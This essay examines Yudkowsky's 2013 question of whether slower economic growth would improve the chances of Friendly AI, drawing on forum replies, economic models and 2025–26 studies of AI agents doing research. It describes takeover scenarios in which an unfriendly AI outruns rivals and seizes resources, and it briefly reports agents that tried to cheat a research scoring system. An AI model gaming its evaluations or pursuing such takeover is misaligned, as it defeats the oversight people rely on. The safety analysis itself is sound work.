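# Would slower economic growth improve the odds of Friendly AI? Yudkowsky's 2013 question and the replies to it

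## What Yudkowsky asked and what exactly is being compared

On 12 June 2013, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence should want less economic growth. Even people who disagree about most economic policy usually want more of it. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, posted the question on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI risk. "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, his name for a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it improves itself.

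He tentatively answered that slower growth is probably good news. He had grown up on books praising economic growth, and he still thought "growth is good" was an excellent first approximation for a future of steady technological progress. But he doubted that the future would be like that. Further down the comment thread, he wrote that the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject it.

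### Friendly AI, takeoff and the Great Stagnation

An Unfriendly AI is as capable as a Friendly one but lacks the good goals. It need not hate anybody. Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives his reasons for expecting such a system to be fatal by default. An agent can be very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gather matter and energy, including the matter in human bodies. Human values are too complicated to fit into an instruction like "make humans happy". The builders therefore have to get human values into the machine and keep its goals stable while it rewrites itself. Coming close may not help. Yudkowsky compares this to a phone number, where dialling nine-tenths of the digits correctly does not connect the caller to somebody 90% similar.

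Yudkowsky thinks the order of arrival matters because an AI that can do AI research can use each improvement to find another. If the returns are high enough, one project outruns the rest of the world, a scenario called local takeoff, or "foom". In his sketch, the leading project starts only seven days ahead of its nearest rival, but its AI gains a large enough technological lead in that time to shut the rival down. The leader's goals then determine the outcome. At the other extreme, many projects trade improvements and none gets far ahead. One Friendly AI among a million equals would then still secure a millionth of the universe for human purposes, which Yudkowsky regards as quite a lot. In both cases somebody has to solve the technical problem before takeoff, but only a local takeoff makes the outcome all-or-nothing. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, though he granted that fast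 progress in open-source chess programs had made the alternative harder to dismiss.

A debate about slowing growth also shaped the question. In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that innovation in rich countries had slowed, which he called the Great Stagnation. Yudkowsky summarises the thesis as a fall in the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain, from about 0.75% a year in developed countries until the mid-1970s to 0.25% afterwards. Robert Gordon was more pessimistic. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he expected six "headwinds", among them ageing, inequality and debt, to reduce long-run American growth to half or less of the 1.9% a year achieved between 1860 and 2007. Others disagreed, and ITIF's *No More Growth* (2012) named Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT as a leading voice for robust productivity growth. Both camps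 assumed that stagnation would be bad.

### The argument

Yudkowsky's case rests on a difference between work that a bigger team can finish sooner and work that it can't. Yudkowsky calls the second quality "serial causal depth". Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had finished discovering electricity, and doubling the number of inventors would not have removed the wait. He offers the chip-maker Intel as evidence. Its research budget was about 17% of its sales, so it could have doubled its research staff, painfully, and it did not do so in order to bring out chips twice as fast. He infers that Intel expects its best discoveries to depend on other discoveries that must come first. (Carl Shulman, who read a draft, pointed out another explanation: Intel may be waiting for discoveries by people outside Intel.)

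With that in hand, the argument of the 2013 post runs as follows.

1. How the long-run future goes depends mostly on whether Friendly AI or Unfriendly AI comes first.
2. Safety research has the greater serial depth. The likeliest way to lose, Yudkowsky thinks, is to run out of time for the long chain of results behind a theory of stable self-improvement. Failure to transfer the right goals is a second possibility.
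3. Capability research gains more from parallel work, because a builder who has no theory of the whole can still cobble many people's pieces together. It probably also gains more from raw computing power.
4. Economic growth feeds both kinds of research.
5. Faster growth therefore brings Unfriendly AI closer by more than it speeds up Friendly AI, and slower growth improves the odds.

A slowdown can help only if it delays Unfriendly AI research more than Friendly AI research. A commenter called mwengler observed that if the proportions of the work stay the same, both kinds of AI come later and the same one comes first. Yudkowsky wished for a world in which the default date for Unfriendly AI was 2055 instead of 2035, and a toy case shows how the later date could help. Suppose that safety research in 2013 still needs thirty results in sequence, and that no amount of money can produce one in less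 than a year. The work would then finish in 2043 at the earliest, eight years too late for a 2035 deadline but twelve years ahead of a 2055 one. If money could halve the time per result, the work could be done by 2028, before either deadline. The toy case therefore depends on an assumption about how far money can speed up the research, which is the point in dispute.

Wei Dai, another commenter, thought Yudkowsky had ranked the two obstacles in the wrong order. Stable self-improvement looked to Dai like a technical problem, and humanity has plenty of technical talent to recruit. Transferring values looked more like a philosophical problem, and humanity has less philosophical talent.

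In the post, Yudkowsky answers three arguments that faster growth would help Friendly AI. The first is that growth gives effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, more to spend on Friendly AI. He agrees, but says growth also enriches the AI field as a whole, which mostly pushes towards Unfriendly AI and can make better use of extra people. The second is that a richer planet might get intelligence amplification (technology that makes humans smarter) sooner, and smarter people might do better at safety research. He answers that the same general advance of science brings Unfriendly AI closer, so the planet could end up with less safety research before amplification and less time to use the amplified minds afterwards. The third is that a richer world will produce more geniuses, to which he answers that some of them will advance Unfriendly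 AI.

Yudkowsky objects to arguments that make growth look good by citing one benefit and leaving out the shortened timeline. The objection is fair, but it also applies to his own argument, since the shortened timeline is one effect among many. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the other effects are likely to be larger.

### One per cent against four, or ten years sooner

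Yudkowsky first asks whether worlds with 4% or 1% real growth have the better chance of Friendly AI. Vaniver, a commenter, noted that production doubles every 18 years at 4% growth and every 70 years at 1%, and suspected that coping with such different rates of change would take very different abilities.

If we make the crude assumption that Unfriendly AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size, we can estimate how much slower growth would delay it. At 4% growth from 2013, output in 2035 would be about 2.4 times its starting level. At 1%, the economy would take about 87 years to grow that much, which would move the deadline from 2035 to about 2100. Yudkowsky's wish for 2055 is a much shorter delay and would require growth of about 2% instead of 4%.

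Later in the thread he proposed another comparison, which he thought was much better. Suppose the world's development from 1913 to 2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that it reached its 2013 level in 2003. Would Friendly AI be in a slightly better position or a slightly worse one? Growth would only have needed to be about a ninth faster, say 3.3% a year instead of 3%.

The choice between these matters because someone who hears "1% or 4%" is likely to picture a poor, quarrelsome world beside a rich, calm one, and to prefer the rich one for reasons that have little to do with AI. Yudkowsky wanted to rule that out. With development held fixed, both worlds are equally rich when a given AI technology comes within reach, so he was not asking whether the present world would be wiser if it were poorer. The worlds differ in how many years people have had to think before that point, and also to grow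 old, fall out and start wars. Faster growth can still be better for the odds of Friendly AI, but only because of what happens during those years.

The ten-year version is the better one to use because it isolates the subject of Yudkowsky's argument and is closer in size to a change that anybody could cause. It also excludes extreme cases. CronoDAS remarked that a world stuck at Roman technology would never have to fear Unfriendly AI, but would be no better off for it. Yudkowsky answered with the opposite case, in which everyone receives an impossibly powerful computer and dies within hours. Neither case helps much in judging a world that grows a little faster or slower than ours.

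Yudkowsky used the term "Everett branches", the parallel histories in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but the argument about growth works just as well with "possible worlds". He said he had thought "half-jokingly and half-anthropically" about investing on the assumption of endless stagnation, because most branches with survivors would be stagnant. RolfAndreassen wondered whether such a filter might explain recent recessions, or Japan's two lost decades, given how good Japan is at robots. The best reply was a parody by gjm, who wrote that the filter also explained why Alan Turing never published his work on computation, why an earthquake killed everyone at the Dartmouth Conference (the 1956 meeting at which AI research got its name), and why Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer components, gave out in the early 1980s. None of these things happened. If survival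 favoured histories with stunted computing, we would expect computing in our own history to be more stunted than it is.

### What slows the growth

Even the ten-year comparison leaves out why growth was faster or slower. People who ask whether X would be better usually mean "all else being equal". Roystgnr pointed out that growth adds up nearly everything people do, so all else cannot be equal, and the question has no definite meaning until someone says what caused the change.

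Kawoomba argued that the cause of a slowdown could reverse the answer. For example, a cold war between China and the United States would slow the world economy but speed up research into technology with military uses, including AI. Kawoomba added that research and development, especially foundational work, is such a small part of world output that almost any side effect can outweigh the general trend. Yudkowsky agreed with that last point in a one-line reply.

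This one-line concession is a large one. If the side effects of a slowdown can outweigh the slowdown itself, then "slower growth helps" is at best true on average across the usual causes of slow growth, and anyone judging the question has to specify the cause to get a usable answer. Yudkowsky had in mind something fairly close to a recession caused by tight monetary policy that cuts every budget equally. An arms race is close to the opposite, and Luke_A_Somers added that a nation at war is less likely than a company to be content with limited, tool-like AI.

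The causation may also run the other way. Elharo suspected that technology drives growth more than growth drives technology, and by 2026 that suspicion had become central to the stagnation debate. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that American productivity growth will average over 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the optimists' case after productivity growth doubled in 2025. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warned against reading too much into the figures so far, and noted that the Congressional Budget Office began to count on AI to raise output per worker in February 2026. If the optimists are right, fast growth is partly a result of capability research that has already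 succeeded, and a slowdown from an unrelated cause, such as a trade dispute, would not undo that research.

### Whose decision it is

In a note added to the post, Yudkowsky clarified that he was asking whether "a good and virtuous person" should avoid chances to help growth along, or seize them. He was not proposing that altruists try to slow the world economy, which he thought would achieve very little and carry its own risks. The question was practical for him because he had ideas for raising a country's growth rate, such as a road system of driverless electric cars, and had thought of collecting them in a post called "The Nice Things We Can't Have". He hesitated to promote anything that would make everyone worse off if it worked, even if it was unlikely to work.

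Jmmcd suspected status quo bias. If growth were two percentage points higher, should the same person start seizing opportunities to slow it? Such efforts might barely affect the world and badly damage the person's other projects, but efforts to speed growth up presumably barely affect the world either. Any good reason to treat the two differently probably lies in ordinary morality, since sabotaging an economy harms people in a way that declining to campaign for growth does not.

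A small effect can still decide a choice when nothing else is at stake, but usually something else is. Drethelin raised the case of someone who could make a lot of money and donate it to Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky agreed that for most start-ups that donate a noticeable share of their wealth, the donations matter more than their effect on economic growth. Such a company adds almost nothing to world output, but its donations could be a large part of the funding for Friendly AI.

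## Does faster growth help capability research more than safety research?

Wei Dai gave a numerical example in a comment on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* Suppose Unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world starts by putting 10 units a year into capability research and 1 into safety research. If the economy never grows, Unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If the economy and both kinds of research grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. Dai thought something might happen in those years to change the outcome. Growth might make that more likely in any given year, but Dai doubted that this would make up for having fewer years.

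We can apply the same numbers to Yudkowsky's two Earths, one growing at 1% a year and the other at 4%. This is only an illustration, which nobody in the thread worked out. The two growth rates differ by far more than any real policy could achieve, which makes the direction of each effect easier to see. If effort grows at a yearly rate g, capability researchers have done 10 × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g units after n years. The total reaches 1,000 after about 70 years on the slow Earth and 41 on the fast one. Safety researchers do a tenth as much each year, so on both Earths they have done 100 units by the deadline, a twentieth of what they need.

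These numbers illustrate mwengler's objection that an even slowdown changes only the date. The same arithmetic applies to Dai's window, which is 1.7 times as long on the slow Earth, but the fast Earth's economy is on average 1.7 times as large during its window. If the yearly chance of a rescue rises in proportion to the economy, the two effects cancel.

So slow growth helps only if growth does less for safety research than for capability research. The table changes one assumption at a time.

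| What growth does for safety research | Slow Earth, by year 70 | Fast Earth, by year 41 | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort keeps pace with the economy | 100 units | 100 units | Neither |
| Growth adds researchers, who work no faster | 70 years of serial time | 41 years of serial time | Slow |
| Growth makes each researcher faster | 100 starting-year equivalents of serial work | 100 equivalents, spread over fewer careers | Fast, slightly |
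| Effort grows 10% a year whatever the economy does | about 7,600 units | about 490 units | Slow |
| Effort grows 1.5 times as fast as the economy | 121 units | 165 units | Fast |

Most of these totals are far below 2,000, but they still matter because Dai chose that figure for clarity and nobody knows the real number.

### More researchers or faster ones

Yudkowsky's argument concerns the case in which growth adds researchers. If Friendly AI needs fifty results, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before, the slow Earth, with seventy years until its deadline, finishes twenty years early, but the fast Earth, with only forty-one, ends up nine results short however many people it hires.

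Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, replied that growth should have the opposite effect. Unless the population also grows, economic growth means that each person gets more done, partly because inventions such as driverless cars and better coffee lids save people time for other things. The number of AI researchers at any time need not change much, but each in effect works longer before retiring and being replaced by someone who has to learn the field from scratch. Growth is then more like slowing time down than speeding it up, and it favours research that is hard to divide among many people.

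If researchers on both Earths speed up in step with the economy, the chain of fifty results is complete in year 41 on the slow Earth and year 28 on the fast one, so both finish in time. The fast Earth also loses less when people retire, because with forty-year careers one generation could work through the whole race, while the slow Earth would have to pass the work to the next generation.

Yudkowsky did not expect Paul Christiano to accept this. When another commenter reported that Christiano had thought it a strong argument, Yudkowsky answered "...odd" and wondered whether the two of them were talking past each other. Christiano then confirmed in the thread that he did think so. He thought growth leaves about the same number of people working at any one time but gives each of them a larger share of the whole project. He expected a richer world to also move some people into AI from other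 work, but only to a small extent. That effect no longer looks small, after a decade in which people and money moved into AI much faster than the economy grew.

I would add a limit that Grace's examples bring out. Saved hours run out.

If freeing researchers from chores can at most double their pace, the fast Earth reaches that limit after 18 years. It ends with serial work equal to about 72 years at the starting pace, compared with 100 on the slow Earth. For Grace's reply to hold over decades, growth has to bring tools that speed up the research itself.

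### How each field responds to income

Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the thread should compare elasticities. The elasticity of safety research is the percentage by which it grows when total income grows by 1%. If capability research grows at the same rate as the economy, faster growth favours safety research only if its elasticity is above one. Cotton-Barratt leaned towards thinking it is, because safety research is a short-term luxury that a prosperous society can better afford, while capability research is more likely to pay for itself soon and so gets funded anyway. With an elasticity of 1.5, safety effort grows by 1.5% a year on the slow Earth and 6% on the fast one, which puts the fast Earth ahead. With an elasticity of 0.5, the slow Earth leads by 83 units of safety effort to 63. Cotton-Barratt offered no measurement and said the question needed more work.

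Yudkowsky pointed out that the movement behind safety research was growing faster than the economy, for reasons unrelated to economic growth. If its effort grows by 10% a year on both Earths, the slow Earth completes its 2,000 units of safety research in year 56, fourteen years before its deadline, while the fast Earth has completed less than a quarter of them by its own deadline. One commenter called this the strongest argument that growth might be bad, and it has by far the largest effect in the model.

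Nearly all of that effect comes from decades of unbroken compounding. On the slow Earth, safety research would overtake capability research in year 27 and be more than ten times as large by year 56. The same commenter noted that a richer economy might make the movement grow faster, and guessed that the elasticity of its growth rate lay between zero and one. That range is too wide to determine which Earth would do better. At one half, the movement would grow by 20% a year on the fast Earth instead of 10%, and the fast Earth would have about 8,900 units to the slow Earth's 7,600.

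### Which kind of research is more serial?

Vaniver suspected that people see their own work as a series of insights that must come one after another, and other people's work as something many people could do in parallel. He suggested testing this by asking whether you would rather have two copies of yourself for six months or one for a year, and then asking the same about somebody in another field. Different answers would be justified only if they reflected a difference between the fields.

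The commenter jimrandomh, who warned that he wanted growth to turn out harmless, argued that capability research was more serial than safety research. Semiconductor research already had so much money that chip-makers had probably used up the gains from working in parallel, while safety research had hardly any money and could still make those gains. If chips set the deadline and growth does not change it, faster growth is clearly good: with 50 years on both Earths, safety researchers do about 64 units of work on the slow-growth Earth and 153 on the fast-growth one. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of AI research also matters, even if chips improve on a fixed schedule.

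Cotton-Barratt doubted that serial work has to stay serial. Institutions such as peer review let mathematicians build on results they have not checked themselves, and mathematicians have opened up new areas fairly quickly that way. He also suspected that Yudkowsky was assuming the handful of people then working on Friendly AI would be the ones to finish it. If many more people joined, the field's growth would matter more than how many years its founders had.

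About ten years later Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares restated the serial-depth argument for what was by then a larger field. In his toy model, safety takes 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can do 900 of them in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, losing two years is fatal, even in exchange for all 900 of the parallel person-years. Soares classed studies of how existing systems behave as parallel work and the search for the right concepts as serial work. He added that leading safety researchers do not "stack", meaning that each new one sets off in a new direction and barely speeds up the others.

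Yudkowsky's critics answered that researchers working in parallel can try many directions at once, and the best of a hundred attempts is likely to beat the best of five. That is true if some directions are much quicker than others, but if every direction takes thirty years, trying a hundred of them at once still takes thirty years.

### What teams of AI agents add

Until recently this argument relied on anecdotes from the history of science. Researchers can now run experiments that vary the size of a team, using AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same tasks and the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, the best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step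 constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. The distinction between serial and parallel work is therefore real. But a fixed budget gives each member of a larger team less computing, while a growing economy can pay for more of everything, so these losses overstate the harm from adding researchers.

Mathematics is a harder test for Yudkowsky's premise, because he expected safety research to be "mathier" than capability research. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, resolving a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. One agent working at the same rate would have needed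 about a century to do that much work. The steps that had to be done in sequence therefore took no more than 88 hours in total.

Some of the work still had to be done in sequence, though. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. OpenAI's staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and later collected the best insights from separate groups and shared them. They also switched to a better-trained model partway through. Scientific American reported that all of this built on several years of work by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI does not say how long a smaller team would have taken, so we can't separate the benefit of more researchers from the benefit of faster ones. The result is still evidence against the idea that deep mathematics must take decades.

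Another result from the same month looks similar but is weaker evidence. Dozens of agents wrote the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using a shared platform. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, it let the agents prove 29,500 intermediate theorems in parallel. They could do this because the steps were already known. Anthropic, whose model did the work, notes that the plan closely follows Andrew Wiles's original proof. When all the steps are written down, one agent can prove the last step while another is still proving the first, but a researcher looking for a new theory does not know the later steps. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician with a grant to do the same job by hand, said we learn nothing about mathematics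 itself from the result.

### Agents working on safety itself

Agents have also begun to do safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work in parallel on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem stands in for humans supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The score runs from 0, if the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 1, if it does as well as one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The agents did best when each started in a different direction. When left to choose, they soon settled on the same few ideas. Soares saw the opposite problem in human researchers, but both problems waste extra workers.

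Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then had teams of five AI agents work on ten faults that public tests can measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten. Experienced human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and on those seven the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because only they could revise their ideas and because their best result came from about 150 attempts.

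These studies refute any claim that safety research as a whole is hard to do in parallel. They provide much less evidence about the part that worried Yudkowsky, because the researchers chose problems that a computer can score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the nine-agent study, reports that the agents' best method brought no statistically significant gain when the company tried it on one of its own production models, and that some agents tried to cheat the scoring. It adds that safety research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capability research does.

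Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain where the fuzziness comes from. Capability researchers can train a model, test it and try again, but safety researchers cannot release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. They study substitutes instead and have to judge how much those reveal. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable, and agents trained to satisfy human judges will tend to make the mistakes that those judges miss. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them as reviewers helps little. If all reviewers are equally accurate and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand opinions is very slightly less reliable than averaging two independent ones.

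This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than his own argument did. Agents may soon prove long chains of theorems quickly, provided that somebody can state the theorems and a machine can check the proofs. The Navier–Stokes problem had an agreed statement and a way to verify the answer. Nobody has yet stated the problem of making a very capable AI safe precisely enough for a solution to be verified in the same way. Until somebody does, extra money will produce safety results faster than anyone can tell which of them to trust.

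Capability research has bottlenecks too. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and that a million automated researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work. How many can work together productively depends on what he calls parallelization technology, such as software for coordinating agents. Improving that technology itself takes research. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents one well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. According to him, researchers have barely studied this question even for capability research, where progress is easy to score, and assessing Yudkowsky's argument requires answering it for safety research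 as well.

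## Do wealth, peace and better institutions outweigh the lost time?

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in the thread under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* His main objection was that even if faster growth does favour capability research, the harm is tiny compared with growth's other effects. He guessed that the benefit from a lower risk of war alone was several orders of magnitude larger than the harm. He also split Yudkowsky's argument into five claims. He did not see how anyone could defend giving any of them more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance that all five are true below 1%.

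He then guessed that, if all five hold, a sustained 1% gain in productivity might make the future 0.1% worse, and each year of it 0.002% worse. One per cent of 0.002% is 0.00002%, or one part in five million. Christiano did not say how he arrived at his guesses about harm, which affect this result as much as the probabilities do.

### Five claims or three

| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
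| 1. Whether Friendly or Unfriendly AI comes first matters most for the future | At most 1/2 | 5:1 to 10:1 in favour |
| 2. This will happen quite soon, and relevant work is under way | At most 1/2 | Irrelevant |
| 3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | At most 1/2 | 2:1 to 4:1, jointly with claim 4 |
| 4. The main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | At most 1/2 | See claim 3 |
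| 5. A 1% boost to this year's economy noticeably affects how parallel AI work is | At most 1/2 | 10:1 or better |
| All of them | Under 1% | Roughly 50% to 66% |

Yudkowsky did not multiply his odds together, but the last row shows their product. He accused Christiano of an "unpacking fallacy". He said that people who have learned that a detailed story is never more likely than any one of its parts can make almost anything look improbable by breaking it into enough parts. A sceptic could once have listed everything a moon landing supposedly required, including unnecessary steps, left out the alternative routes, and concluded that nobody would ever get there.

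So he shortened the list. Claim 2 did not matter to him, since even 80 years would not make him relax. He merged claims 3 and 4 into the claim that Friendly AI includes some problems that require insight and cannot be split among many people working in parallel. He called this the weak point of his case. He thought claim 5 followed almost automatically from claim 1, because a richer planet would have more AI researchers.

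Five claims at 50% each multiply to about 3%, and three multiply to 12.5%. Cutting the list from five claims to three therefore makes the argument four times as likely, even if the probability of each claim stays the same. Yudkowsky's higher odds multiply the result by another four or five. The largest disagreements over single claims are about the first and the last, which he thought close to obvious.

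Christiano did not accept that he had committed a fallacy. Yudkowsky had described one specific route by which growth does harm, and denying a specific route is a disjunctive claim, because the story fails if any part of it fails. Even most events that did happen were unlikely beforehand, as every winning lottery number was. Christiano also disputed the two claims that Yudkowsky found obvious. A future civilisation will build nanotechnology as well as AI, but it does not follow that the type of nanotechnology determines how good that civilisation is. And nobody would say that growth in 1600 or 1800 mattered mainly because it made AI research more parallel. The further growth is from the AI work, the more its indirect effects dominate. That last point is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2013, because the AI work is now well under way.

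Another commenter spent a few hours researching the psychology of unpacking. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in 1994 that people think death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is more likely than death from "natural causes", and physicians at Stanford made the same kind of mistake. These experiments concern lists joined by "or", so they do not show that Yudkowsky's fallacy exists. If anything, they suggest that Christiano may be overestimating the benefits of growth, since his case for it is a long list of ways it might help.

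The dispute over probability also matters less than either man's tone suggests. Using a probability of 66% instead of 1% raises Christiano's figure for a one-year gain to about 0.0013%, which is still very small. Yudkowsky replied that he needed only the direction of the effect. If AI decides the long-run future, he argued, today's growth matters to that future only through AI, so even a small harmful effect counts against growth. This argument holds only if growth has no opposing benefits, and he admitted that its "nice effects on nice things" might add up to one.

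### What growth speeds up and what it leaves alone

A month before the thread, Christiano (2013) asked in *The value of prosperity* what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1%. His answer, which he repeated to Yudkowsky, depends on which things growth speeds up and which it doesn't, because speeding everything up equally would change only the dates.

Growth speeds up nearly everything people are trying to do, such as research, education and better government. It does not speed up ageing or natural disasters. Some causes of war, accidents and resource depletion speed up with the economy, and others do not. If people are mostly trying to do good things, faster growth means more of what they want, and less of what they don't want, happens before the world reaches any given technology.

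Suppose, for illustration, that a great-power war has a 0.5% chance of starting in any year, however fast the economy grows, and that a dangerous AI technology is 100 years away. The chance of a war before then is about 39%. If the same development takes 90 years, the chance falls to 36%. But if the yearly chance of war rises in proportion to the pace of development, the chance stays at about 39%. Christiano's argument needs only that the yearly chance rises more slowly than the pace of development, but he offered no evidence about how much it rises.

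Yudkowsky wanted a concrete path from growth to a better outcome with AI. He doubted that moderately slower growth leads to world wars, and he did not see how terrorists could matter to AI when they would never have the best-funded laboratories. Christiano thought it odd to demand a single story for a broad tendency, but he offered three examples of how growth could help. Someone deciding whether to run an AI or delay could correctly choose to delay. Someone could argue that one line of research is safer than another, and colleagues could recognize that the argument is good. A government that is not fighting a war could have attention to spare for coordinating AI researchers.

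"How did this happen as a result of economic growth," Yudkowsky asked. In the faster world, people face the same decision after fewer years of thought. Christiano answered that fewer wars will have occurred before they reach it, and that each person will have learned more, because people age at the same rate while education gets more efficient. The answer about wars is better because it meets Yudkowsky's test of holding development fixed, whereas the extra learning per person has to be weighed against the years of thought that the faster world loses.

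Local takeoff, in which one project outruns everybody else, was only part of the disagreement, though Yudkowsky suspected it was the real source. Christiano gave a very fast local takeoff a small probability, but he expected education and good discussion to help even then. He could not understand how anyone could be confident enough of that scenario to let a tiny effect within it outweigh the effects of growth in every other scenario. They had argued about takeoff before, and Yudkowsky set the question aside as one they would not resolve in a comment thread.

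### Richer, or richer sooner?

Christiano later became more guarded about progress. *On progress and prosperity* (Christiano 2014) examined the common argument that progress has made life much better in the past, so more of it should be very valuable. He accepted this for people living in the next century, or even the next five centuries, but not for the very long run, because progress must eventually level off. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century more pleasant, but later events would then have been the same, only a hundred years sooner. Faster progress does shorten our exposure to asteroids and other outside threats, but he put the risk from these below 0.01% a year. He argued that people create most of the serious dangers themselves, and that progress hastens these dangers almost as much as it hastens the means of coping with them.

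He also distinguished being rich from getting rich quickly, and said it was speculative that faster progress makes people nicer. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, had based his account of growth on the same distinction in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). Growth promotes trade, which makes people more sympathetic to foreigners. It also promotes democracy and stability, and gives people time for reflection. But these benefits seem to depend on how much an economy produces, not on how fast it reached that level. Tomasik therefore asked how much wisdom the world gains per unit of GDP. He suspected that it gains more when growth is slow, just as crystals have fewer defects when they grow slowly. If people in the Middle Ages had raced to the edge of building AI, their institutions would have improved along the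 way, but less than they did over several more centuries.

Tomasik's list also has entries on the other side. Conditions are fairly good now and might get worse, for example through another cold war. The investor Peter Thiel is said to believe that people cooperate more easily when there is growth to share. Some items could go either way. A country short of money may sign a disarmament treaty, or it may cut the "luxury" of risk analysis. Growth in poor countries may spread democracy but also add competitors to an arms race. Tomasik called the overall effect unclear.

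How much the distinction matters depends on what determines when AI arrives. If AI arrives when the economy reaches a certain size, the fast world and the slow one are equally rich at that moment. But if AI arrives after a certain total of research, the fast world is richer when it comes. In Wei Dai's example of this second case, the slow Earth's economy has doubled by the time capability researchers finish, and the fast Earth's has grown fivefold. The fast Earth therefore has more of whatever benefits wealth brings to peace and good government when people have to make decisions about AI. Yudkowsky's rule that both worlds are equally developed at the crucial moment is an assumption about AI, and it favours his side.

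Eli Tyre, another commenter, favored prosperity because of its effect on people's mood. He wanted advanced AI to be developed in a society with high trust and little scarcity, and feared that slow enough growth would make everybody "bitter and cutthroat". In a related exchange, one person expected a slump to make voters take more technological risks to restore growth. Another found it just as easy to argue that slow growth makes people pessimistic about technology, while a boom makes them reckless. Nobody offered a historical comparison. Arguments about mood can support either conclusion, so they deserve less weight than the argument about war.

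### A model in which rich societies buy safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, modelled the benefits of wealth mathematically in 2019, and later rewrote the work with the economist Philip Trammell. They track the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, given that none has happened yet. If X is the hazard rate added up over all future years, the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). Survival is possible only if X is finite, so the hazard rate must eventually fall and keep falling, because even a small constant risk would make X infinite.

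Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, first assume that the risk of catastrophe in any year depends only on the level of technology. Faster growth then means fewer years at each level. This improves the odds of survival if the risk eventually fades, but if it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. A permanent halt is the worst choice because the present risk then continues forever.

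They then add a planner who can buy safety. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and let x be the fraction it actually consumes. The rest goes on safety measures, or is income that society gives up by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is

hazard = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, α measures how much danger technology adds, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. A third number, γ, measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption. With γ at 1.5, a society four times as rich gets half as much benefit from another 1% of consumption. Meanwhile it has more to lose, because life has become better. Both changes make it willing to pay more for safety.

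Risk therefore follows an upside-down U. A poor society spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate rises along with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts cutting x, and the hazard rate falls. In an example where α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year, risk first rises by 2% a year and in the long run falls by 0.4% a year. Consumption still grows, but only by 0.8% a year, because the rest of the growth goes to safety. In this example, today's risk is 0.1% a year, risk peaks 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%.

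Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let technology jump ahead by ten years, which is close to the comparison that Yudkowsky preferred. Society skips a decade of risk, and its chance of survival rises slightly, by about 0.7 percentage points. If ten fewer years of safety research would lower the chance of Friendly AI by even one percentage point, the jump would do more harm than good.

The direction of the effect depends on the parameters.

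- If β is no greater than α, even spending all new income on safety cannot bring the risk down. Catastrophe is then unavoidable unless consumption falls to nothing, and the speed of growth makes no difference.
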